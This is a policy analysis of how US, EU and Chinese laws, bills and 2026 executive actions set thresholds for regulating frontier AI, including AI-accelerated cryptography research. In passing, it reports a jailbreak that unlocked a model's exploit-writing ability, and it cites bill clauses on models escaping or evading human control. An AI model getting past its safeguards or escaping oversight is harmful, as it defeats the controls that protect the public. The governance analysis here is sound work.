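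In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation to train frontier models. Amendments negotiated with the governor replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it met thresholds for both computation (10²⁶ operations) and revenue (above $50 million in the previous year). A company with billions of dollars from investors but no product to sell could therefore have trained the world's most capable model without counting as one.

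The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of that draft, mostly closes the gap. Anyone who trains a model above the computation line would be a frontier developer, with or without revenue. The bill adds two higher tiers based on revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion, while a "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. Both tiers require revenue, so a company that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would still be in the lowest tier.

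The duties grow with each tier, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every frontier developer would have to publish a report when it deploys a new model and notify the government of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly independent audit. Very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continually whether their safeguards are adequate.

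### What a proxy gains and loses

The main advantage of a proxy is certainty. A company can work out before training whether a model will cross a computation threshold, and an inspector can check the answer against the company's records. Two accountants adding up a company's revenue should reach nearly the same figure, while estimates of how much AI research has sped up differ far more.

Training compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, as two models from 2024 show. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text), with 37 billion of the model's parameters active at a time. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Meta's total. The European presumption would therefore apply to the Llama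 model but not to V3, even though DeepSeek reported that its base model beat Meta's on most tests.

A model can also become more capable after training without any increase in its training computation. For example, it may solve harder problems if it has longer to reason or if a company runs many copies of it. Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, and a rule that counts only the small model's own training would miss most of the computation behind it. The first version of New York's law covered some models made this way.

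The total doesn't reflect safeguards either. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so they would have had the same total, although Mythos would have been much more useful to an attacker.

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between computation and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for fixed thresholds to work well. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with thresholds based on computation and training cost. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but imposes lighter duties.

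In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that regulators should use computation as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, but should not use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. This seems to be the best argument for a computation threshold, because a false alarm then leads to little more than an unnecessary evaluation. The filter would still miss dangerous models below the threshold.

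That problem is likely to grow as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched three years later with about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to take such advances into account when reviewing its threshold. But the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold, whereas the European Commission can move its own in either direction. Raising a threshold is a sensible way to exempt companies that have fallen behind the frontier, but it makes much less sense for weapons risks, because a model that could help someone make a toxin in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029.

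### Thresholds based on harm

The FRONTIER Act uses computation and revenue only to determine who has duties. The government's power to stop a model depends on "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must contribute by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

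If the Secretary of Commerce found that such a risk was imminent, the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The power over internal use matters for AI research because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Faster research would not itself be a ground for an order, so a company that doubled its pace would be affected only if the Secretary could connect one of its models to a particular kind of disaster.

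The weapons clause also may not cover acceleration. It applies only to "assistance that is not publicly available", and the bill excludes information that people can find elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Suppose a model reads 200 published papers and produces in a day a plan that would have taken a team a year. Every fact in the plan was already public, and the model's contribution was the time saved. The developer could argue that the exclusion applies. The government could reply that nobody had published the plan and that the assistance consisted of more than information. The bill's wording doesn't clearly settle the matter.

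The FRONTIER Act also leaves companies to identify the risk thresholds in their own frameworks, subject to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary would set. A large developer would have to comply with whatever framework it published, so definitions like those Anthropic and OpenAI already use could gain legal force. A company might respond by writing a vaguer framework.

The Great American AI Act draft has the same figures for deaths and damage, and its definitions don't mention accelerated research. The nearest provision would have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compare countries' progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence". The provision doesn't name any milestones, and nothing would happen automatically when a country reached one.

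Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model. The threshold is again more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and the harm would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. Unlike Anthropic's own policy, this test for blocking a model does not depend on the pace of AI progress. Safety advocates criticised the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the risk thresholds.

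### Two bills that name accelerated research

S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report "materially concerning" behaviour by a model. The bill's examples include "automated research and development in national security domains" and automated research towards increasingly powerful AI.

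H.R. 9477, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers, with or without government contracts, to report evidence that a model, "when unprompted", had shown the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The duty would apply only if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

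S. 4656 refers to automated research, while H.R. 9477 refers to research that AI accelerates or automates. The research examples in S. 4656 might therefore not cover a model that made human weapons designers three times as fast without replacing any of them, though they would probably cover a system that did the designers' work without human help but no faster. S. 4656 also doesn't define "national security domains", so battery research might qualify, since submarines and drones need batteries.

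Under S. 4656, the behaviour is reportable only if the contractor has not already disclosed it to the Department. The threshold therefore depends more on prior disclosure than on how dangerous the behaviour is. For example, a contractor that told the Department in January that its model could automate weapons research would not have to report the model doing so in June.

#### What counts as "materially"

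American securities law also uses the word "material", for facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Decades of court decisions have shown companies roughly what that means, but nothing comparable exists for the speed of research. The definition of "material" uplift that Gupta and colleagues used for weapons planning at least required a measurement, but neither bill requires one.

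H.R. 9477 doesn't specify a baseline either. If each of five successive models makes a company's research 1.15 times as fast as the previous one did, the company might reasonably decide that no single step is material, even though together they make its research about twice as fast. If the baseline were work without AI, almost any current frontier model might qualify, and the report would provide little information.

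#### What counts as "unprompted"

This word could exclude most of the acceleration happening now. Models speed up AI research mainly by writing code and running experiments when researchers tell them to. If every instruction counts as a prompt, a company whose staff direct thousands of agents to improve its next model would have nothing to report under this clause. Anthropic might not have had to report the acceleration that led it to invoke its own threshold in November.

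On a looser reading, a model acts unprompted when it goes beyond its instructions. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to fix a bug in a training program and find that it has also redesigned the training method. Many cases would be hard to classify, such as an agent that works for a week from the instruction "make this model better".

The drafters may have wanted to exclude behaviour that testers elicit on purpose, as they did in the bill's clause on models that evade human control. That makes sense for deception, since a model that deceives people only when a test pushes it to is less worrying. But researchers measure acceleration by giving people or models set tasks, so the same exclusion would rule out the best evidence. The danger from faster AI research also doesn't depend on whether a person asked for it, so the acceleration clause would be better without the word.

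The clauses on cyberattacks and weapons in H.R. 9477 don't contain that limit. They cover capabilities that "could materially enable or accelerate" an attack or a weapon. The weapons clause also requires the model to provide uplift to people who "would not otherwise possess such capabilities" at a dangerous scale, speed or level of sophistication. It might therefore not cover a model that helps a state laboratory finish a weapon a year earlier, if the laboratory could already make the weapon without it. The government could argue that the laboratory had lacked the capability at that speed.

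#### Who decides, and what follows

Under H.R. 9477, the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" that determine which models the bill covers. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model has the capabilities that developers must report, so the meaning of "materially accelerate" would affect both which models are covered and what developers report. The Secretary could also add reportable capabilities by regulation, which would be one way to fix the problem with "unprompted".

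After that, the developer would judge whether its model had crossed the threshold. It would have seven days to report, and the Commerce Department could demand records and fine it up to $2 million for each day of a violation. The government could use the report itself to enforce the reporting law or respond to a security risk, but not otherwise to regulate the developer or bring a case against it. This limit should make companies more willing to report doubtful cases. The bill would not require a company to slow down.

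Under S. 4656, the Secretary of Defense would designate the models. The contractor would again have seven days to report after discovering behaviour that the Department's guidance specified, or that "a reasonable person would deem likely to be material". The guidance would have to include examples and be updated as AI capabilities change, so it might eventually contain a usable threshold. The reporting section sets no fine, so the Department would presumably have to rely on its ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

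A reporting duty can be worded more vaguely than a ban because an unnecessary report does little harm. The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September would permanently prohibit any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Existing models already exceed most people at some cognitive tasks and fall short at others, so a court would need to know which tasks count and which humans to compare the system with.

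### Export controls

Section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". Several agencies jointly identify these technologies, and the Commerce Department then decides which exports need a licence. The agencies must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread.

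That standard is broad enough to cover a model that greatly speeds up weapons research, but it sets no cut-off for "essential". The last factor would probably count against controlling a model that anyone can already download. The procedure also requires public notice and comment, which can take months. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used a letter to impose export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models.

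In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, from AsiaOne (October 2026), reports that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and that it covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through a website or app. A foreign laboratory could therefore use a restricted Chinese model online to accelerate its research, even if it could not install the model on its own computers. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, from ChinaTalk (October 2026),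 adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the federal bills had become law by early December. S. 4656 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 2 June, and H.R. 9477 dates from later that month. Neither appeared to have moved beyond committee. The Great American AI Act remained a discussion draft, but its provisions on frontier models became the basis of the FRONTIER Act.

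The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for the committee to consider it in September and to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It was still a proposal at the start of November. Eleven other AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

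This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the form AI legislation will take as unclear. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special panel on AI because it would reduce their authority. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, calls for such a panel specifically to deal with automated AI research.

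State laws are therefore the main binding American rules that use these thresholds, and a federal law could displace them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the FRONTIER Act's ban on overlapping state rules.

| Law or proposal | Measure | Cut-off | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training computation | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Commerce Department | Reports to the government |
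| EU AI Act (in force) | Training computation and other criteria | 10²⁵ operations, open to challenge | European Commission | Evaluation, risk reduction, security and incident reports |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Training computation and revenue | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million for heavier duties | Set in the law | Published framework and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training computation and revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million | Set in the law | Published framework and incident reports |
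| FRONTIER Act, coverage (bill) | Training computation, revenue and spending | 10²⁶ operations; higher tiers from $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending | Set in the bill; Under Secretary may raise it | Reports, then audits and outside verification |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (bill) | Imminent risk of a disaster | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction of the model |
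| Great American AI Act (draft) | Training computation and revenue | 10²⁶ operations and $50 million; $500 million for large developers | Set in the draft | Transparency duties and outside audits |
| S. 4656 (bill) | Automated research and other behaviour | "Materially concerning" | Secretary of Defense for models; contractor for behaviour | Report within 7 days |
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Unprompted ability to speed up or automate AI research | "Materially" | Secretary of Commerce for models; developer for behaviour | Report within 7 days |
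| Export Control Reform Act, section 1758 (in force) | Importance to national security | "Essential" | Several agencies, then the Commerce Department | Export licence |
| China's draft controls (proposed) | Type of technology | Inclusion in a list of 23 | Commerce ministry | Export controls |

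## How has the US government decided cases in 2026?

While Congress debated its bills, the executive branch acted on advanced AI at least three times for national-security reasons. An executive order created a secret test of how much models could help with cyberattacks. An export-control letter led Anthropic to shut down two models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, then responded to weaknesses that AI companies had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private.

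| Case | What officials assessed | Cut-off | Who decided | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June | Cyber capability in tests | Classified | Director of the NSA | Up to 30 days' early access for the government, if the developer agrees |
| Letter to Anthropic, June | Reportedly, a way around a model's safeguards | None published | Secretary of Commerce | Licence for any foreign access |
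| Cryptography, autumn | Findings that AI companies reported | None published | NSA, with other agencies | Public warning and, reportedly, a request to pause research |

Only the cryptography case was mainly about faster research. The other two were about how a model could help an attacker, but they show how officials decide such cases when no law sets a numerical threshold.

### A classified test of cyber capability

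On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The departments also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the final decision, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

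This is a capability threshold for one field. A model that greatly sped up toxin design or AI research would fall outside it unless the model was also good at cyberattacks. Even within the field, the coverage is unclear because the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities". A test of how quickly a model finds software faults would presumably count, but a test of whether it can do new mathematics on a cipher might not.

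Under the order, the director makes "such a determination", which could mean setting the cut-off, deciding whether a particular model has reached it, or both. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, it means the decision about a particular model. If the director does both, nothing in the order prevents the NSA from seeing a model's score before setting the cut-off. The same problem arises when AI companies choose their tests after seeing the results.

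The consequences of being covered are fairly mild. A developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The executive order also states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

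The order's early access covers the 30 days before a planned release, so a company never has to provide it for a model it keeps to itself. This is a serious gap for accelerated research. Anthropic and OpenAI found the cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and early access might have begun only after the discovery.

CBS News reported that the administration finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that officials were still withholding the framework in early November. As a result, outsiders don't know how high the threshold is or how many models have reached it, though they know who sets it and roughly what it measures.

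It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is. Conner calls it a "de facto" licensing system. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or say what test they failed, so outsiders can't tell whether officials applied the June threshold or used their own judgement.

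A company has good reason to cooperate even when the law doesn't require it to. WSGR Data Advisor noted that the order's bar on licensing doesn't mention export controls, and that a covered model would be a strong candidate for them. Anthropic's models were placed under export controls ten days after Trump signed the order, before the framework existed.

### The letter that shut down two models

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either version. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled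 both versions for everyone.

The reported cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. An American company told senior officials that researchers had found one. The jailbreak reportedly gave users the model's full ability to find unknown faults in software and write working code to exploit them. If so, ordinary customers could get help that Anthropic had meant to reserve for a small group of defenders.

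A jailbreak makes a capability available to more people, but its existence doesn't show how much faster they can work. To estimate that, officials would need to know how reliably the jailbreak worked, how much skill it took, and whether attackers could already get similar help from other models. Mayer Brown's account of the letter includes no such estimate.

The letter did cite two legal standards. One, from the Export Control Reform Act, allows controls on technologies "essential" to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither standard has a numerical cut-off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter that applied them.

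#### Is using a model an export?

People usually use a model by sending it text over the internet. The model stays on the company's computers, and the user receives only its answers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website when it sent the letter.

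The letter instead treated remote access to the model as a "release" of controlled technology. Mayer Brown sees this as novel and points out that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The letter's supporters could reply that the department's old opinions concerned ordinary software, and that a foreign intelligence service gains much more from a model that can write an attack for it.

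A second dispute is whether a model counts as "technology". The law defines technology as information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any item for which these models were necessary. The department's regulations list "models" as a form of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and cannot have referred to systems like Claude.

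The military-intelligence ground seems better supported, since the models' reported abilities would plainly interest a foreign intelligence service. But that rule concerns particular countries, and the letter applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

#### How the shutdown ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not restore access to Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, became available again first. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model, because they could check a short list of infrastructure operators but not the general public.

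On the same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI described this as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. Within a month of the order, the government had influenced who could use the newest models of two companies, one by letter and the other by request.

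The shutdown lasted 18 days. The department withdrew the licence requirement, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. The withdrawal removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide whether access to a model is an export, so other companies still don't know whether the department will use the same power against them.

A vague standard does more harm here than in a reporting law. If an official misjudges an "unacceptable risk", customers worldwide lose a tool, including defenders who use it to find faults before attackers do. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could later publish a control specifying the technical features of concern. Other developers would then know which features to test for before a release.

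### AI speeds up the search for weaknesses in codes

The clearest case so far of AI accelerating research with consequences for national security is in cryptography. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks from its model Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The other was on a deliberately weakened version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers.

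Neither result affected any system in use. HAWK was only a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST. The AES attack worked on a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling, and even that would take far more computing resources than anyone has. Cryptographers study weakened versions to estimate the full cipher's safety margin.

#### How much faster was the research?

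The model found, developed and checked its attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, after HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The acceleration can't be calculated from these figures. Nobody recorded how many hours the experts spent on HAWK, and they had not found this attack when the two years ended, so no one knows how long they would have needed. Dividing the 17,520 hours in two years by 60 therefore gives a meaningless acceleration of 292.

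Anthropic also reports that the new attack on weakened AES is 200 to 800 times as fast as the best earlier one. This figure compares two attacks and doesn't measure how much faster anyone did the research. A regulator could easily confuse the two speed-ups, since both come from the same project.

In the AES project, the model took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Even if the model had found the attack instantly, the project would have taken about four weeks instead of five. The researchers verified the HAWK attack more quickly because they could run it.

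The skill needed may have changed more than the time needed. The person who directed the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in that branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on managing the project. In the AES work, the model at first produced firm claims that there was nothing to find. A researcher told it to keep looking for new ideas and sent only three more substantive messages over the three days that led to the main discovery. Each result cost about $100,000 in model use, which many governments and some criminal groups could afford.

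Anthropic handled publication itself. It told HAWK's designers in June, consulted US officials and companies, and then published both attacks in full. It also helped three universities build a public set of cryptographic problems for testing models. A threshold could be based on models' scores on these problems, but nobody has set a cut-off score or a consequence for reaching it.

The July article raised the question of what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences. Anthropic thought the answer would need input from universities, government and industry. The companies and the government had to work out an answer in private within a few months.

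#### The undisclosed findings

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods used on the internet. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers.

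VandeHei reports that the matter had been discussed privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On this account, the baseline was what people had expected, and the decision rested partly on a forecast. Both are reasonable grounds for an early response, but they are hard to turn into a rule. Two companies making identical progress could disagree on whether it was "faster than expected" if one had been more optimistic. The companies have also said they won't publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders can't calculate how much the models accelerated the research.

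On 2 December the NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It referred to "recent discoveries" that AI companies had disclosed, but named no company or algorithm. In a joint statement with two other government offices, it said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Eight large technology companies backed the call to move faster. A cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* called such a warning "quite rare".

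Two days earlier, Anthropic had published different results, on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards themselves. The joint statement of 5 December confirmed that these papers were unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses, though many people had assumed that they prompted the warning. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a panel of independent cryptographers found the published method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

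The NSA's reason for urgency would apply even if no one could use the weaknesses for years. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A diplomatic cable sent today may need to stay secret until 2040, and changing the encryption in 2030 won't protect a copy an adversary has already stored. Some equipment also has its cryptography built in so deeply that owners would have to replace the hardware to change it.

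How far the people involved moved their own deadlines is the best public clue to how seriously they took the findings. A June order required agencies to move their high-value systems to new cryptography by 2030 or 2031, depending on the use, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were moving up their own migrations from several years away to the first half of 2027. NIST promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards. These dates reflect caution as well as danger, and also depend on how hard it is to switch, since a young software company can replace its encryption more easily than an air force can.

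#### The reported pause

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary of the report (2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*), the agency made the request weeks before the public warning and wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA.

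Reuters reported more on 6 December, citing sources who said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google had almost stopped its own in November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei wrote the same day that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied.

According to Reuters, the NSA had also proposed rules for any research that continued. People doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need government security clearances, and the agency would see significant findings first. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* adds that the rules might limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Clearances generally go only to US citizens, so the clearance rule could exclude many of the companies' researchers.

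These proposals begin to set a threshold with the words "sensitive" and "significant", but the public reports define neither. A mathematician might consider a 200-fold improvement in an attack significant, while a bank might consider it irrelevant because the attack is still impossible to carry out. A rule could avoid this problem by requiring companies to report every new attack on a cipher in use, but this would produce a great many reports about harmless attacks.

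On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Three days earlier, the companies had said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. The NSA could have discouraged one narrow line of research and still believed it wasn't slowing AI in general, but that possibility does not show what it asked the companies to do.

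If the agency did make such a request, it would be even harder to challenge than the June letter. The letter cited laws, and a customer could take the department to court over it. A company that depends on the government's goodwill is unlikely to sue over a private request that cites no law.

### The dispute of about 1980

The NSA had a similar conflict with academic cryptographers around 1980. In the 1970s, universities began publishing powerful new encryption methods in a field the agency was used to having largely to itself. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that discussing such work at international meetings could violate arms-export rules. The agency said he had acted on his own. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted it within months after protests.

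The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then argued publicly that some cryptographic research could harm national security. In 1981 a study group that included academics and an NSA representative recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publishing them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. As in 2026, there was no published test of what was too sensitive, and the agency would judge each case as it came.

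The 1980 system applied to finished papers, and authors could ignore the agency's advice. The reported 2026 request concerned whether companies should do the research at all. It would also be more effective, because a few companies own the most capable models and officials can contact all of them quickly, whereas in 1980 they had to persuade researchers at many universities.

Academic cryptography continued to grow, and openly published methods now protect most of the internet. This is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that open cryptography research is too dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the present dispute, because the most famous results of the 1970s were new ways to protect messages, while the undisclosed findings of 2026 are weaknesses in protections people already use.

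### The case for secrecy and discretion

Some secrecy is clearly justified. If the NSA had named the weak algorithms on 2 December, every hostile intelligence service would have known where to look years before most organisations could replace the algorithms. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials also feared China might steal the companies' work and build on it. A small team's results are easier to protect than those of several hundred people.

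There are also reasons to keep a benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, or stop just short of the cut-off. The questions might also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA considers possible, or has carried out itself.

Discretion helps when the danger changes. The June order was written with software faults in mind, but by the autumn officials were worried about new mathematics. A fixed list of tests drawn up in June could easily have missed that danger. Discretion let officials respond to a private warning from the companies without first proving that a model had passed a set score. VandeHei, who considers the NSA the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models for such dangers, calls its approach "smart, proactive thinking".

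### A threshold that developers cannot see

A developer can't plan around a threshold it doesn't know. WSGR Data Advisor notes that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate", that the June order sets no deadline for a reply, and that a developer can do little to contest the result. A company might spend months preparing a release before learning that its model is covered, or hold back a harmless model because it wrongly guessed that the model was covered.

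The government could remove most of this uncertainty without revealing how to carry out attacks. Schools keep exam questions secret but publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. The government could announce which kinds of capability it tests, how soon it will answer and who reviews a disputed result. It might have to keep the exact cut-off classified to stop developers from aiming just below it, but that wouldn't justify withholding the whole framework.

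Keeping decisions secret also prevents people outside the government from learning from its mistakes. If the administration has rejected several models, each rejection is evidence about whether its threshold is too strict or too lax, but outsiders can't examine that evidence or check whether officials treated similar models alike.

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) describes how secrecy in December left the public relying on rumours. As he understands it, the cryptographers who knew the details had promised not to discuss them. He fears that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption and break important systems in the process. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government.

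His last suggestion addresses a conflict of interest at the NSA, which protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones. The same flaw may endanger American systems and help the agency spy on foreign ones. With a "first look" at new findings, the agency could exploit flaws before anyone fixed them. Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws is tilted towards secrecy. Because the agency has both jobs, outsiders have more reason than usual to want to see the threshold it sets, even if that threshold may be sensible.

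### Does slowing research stop adversaries?

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, made the main argument against a pause (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts also think research controls would harm national security. In *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Constantin (2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

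The HAWK result supports her view. A model found the weakness while the method was still a candidate, so the designers learned of it before anyone depended on the method. Rules that stopped commercial users from looking for such weaknesses would also stop many of the people who test new standards, but would not stop attackers who have their own models.

Her argument is strongest if rivals can make the same discoveries independently. Suppose banks need 18 months to replace a weak cipher, and a rival needs 24 months to find the weakness alone but only 6 if it steals American research. If the companies prevent the theft, the banks finish with 6 months to spare; otherwise, the banks are exposed for a year. Secrecy matters a great deal here, but the companies could achieve it by guarding their results while continuing to work.

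Now suppose the rival is only 12 months from finding the weakness on its own. The banks will be exposed for 6 months even if nothing leaks, and pausing American research won't change that. A pause could make things worse if there is a second, undiscovered weakness, because the rival would be more likely to find it first. But stopping at the theory might be wise if further research would mainly turn a theoretical weakness into a working attack that needs few resources and could be stolen.

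The two sides therefore agree on more than they appear to in public. Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure, and the companies have withheld their methods while supporting the government's warning. They disagree with advocates of a pause about whether to keep looking. The answer depends on how far behind the rivals are and how well the companies can protect what they find. The NSA may have good estimates of both, but it hasn't published them.

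## How could a regulator define an impact threshold?

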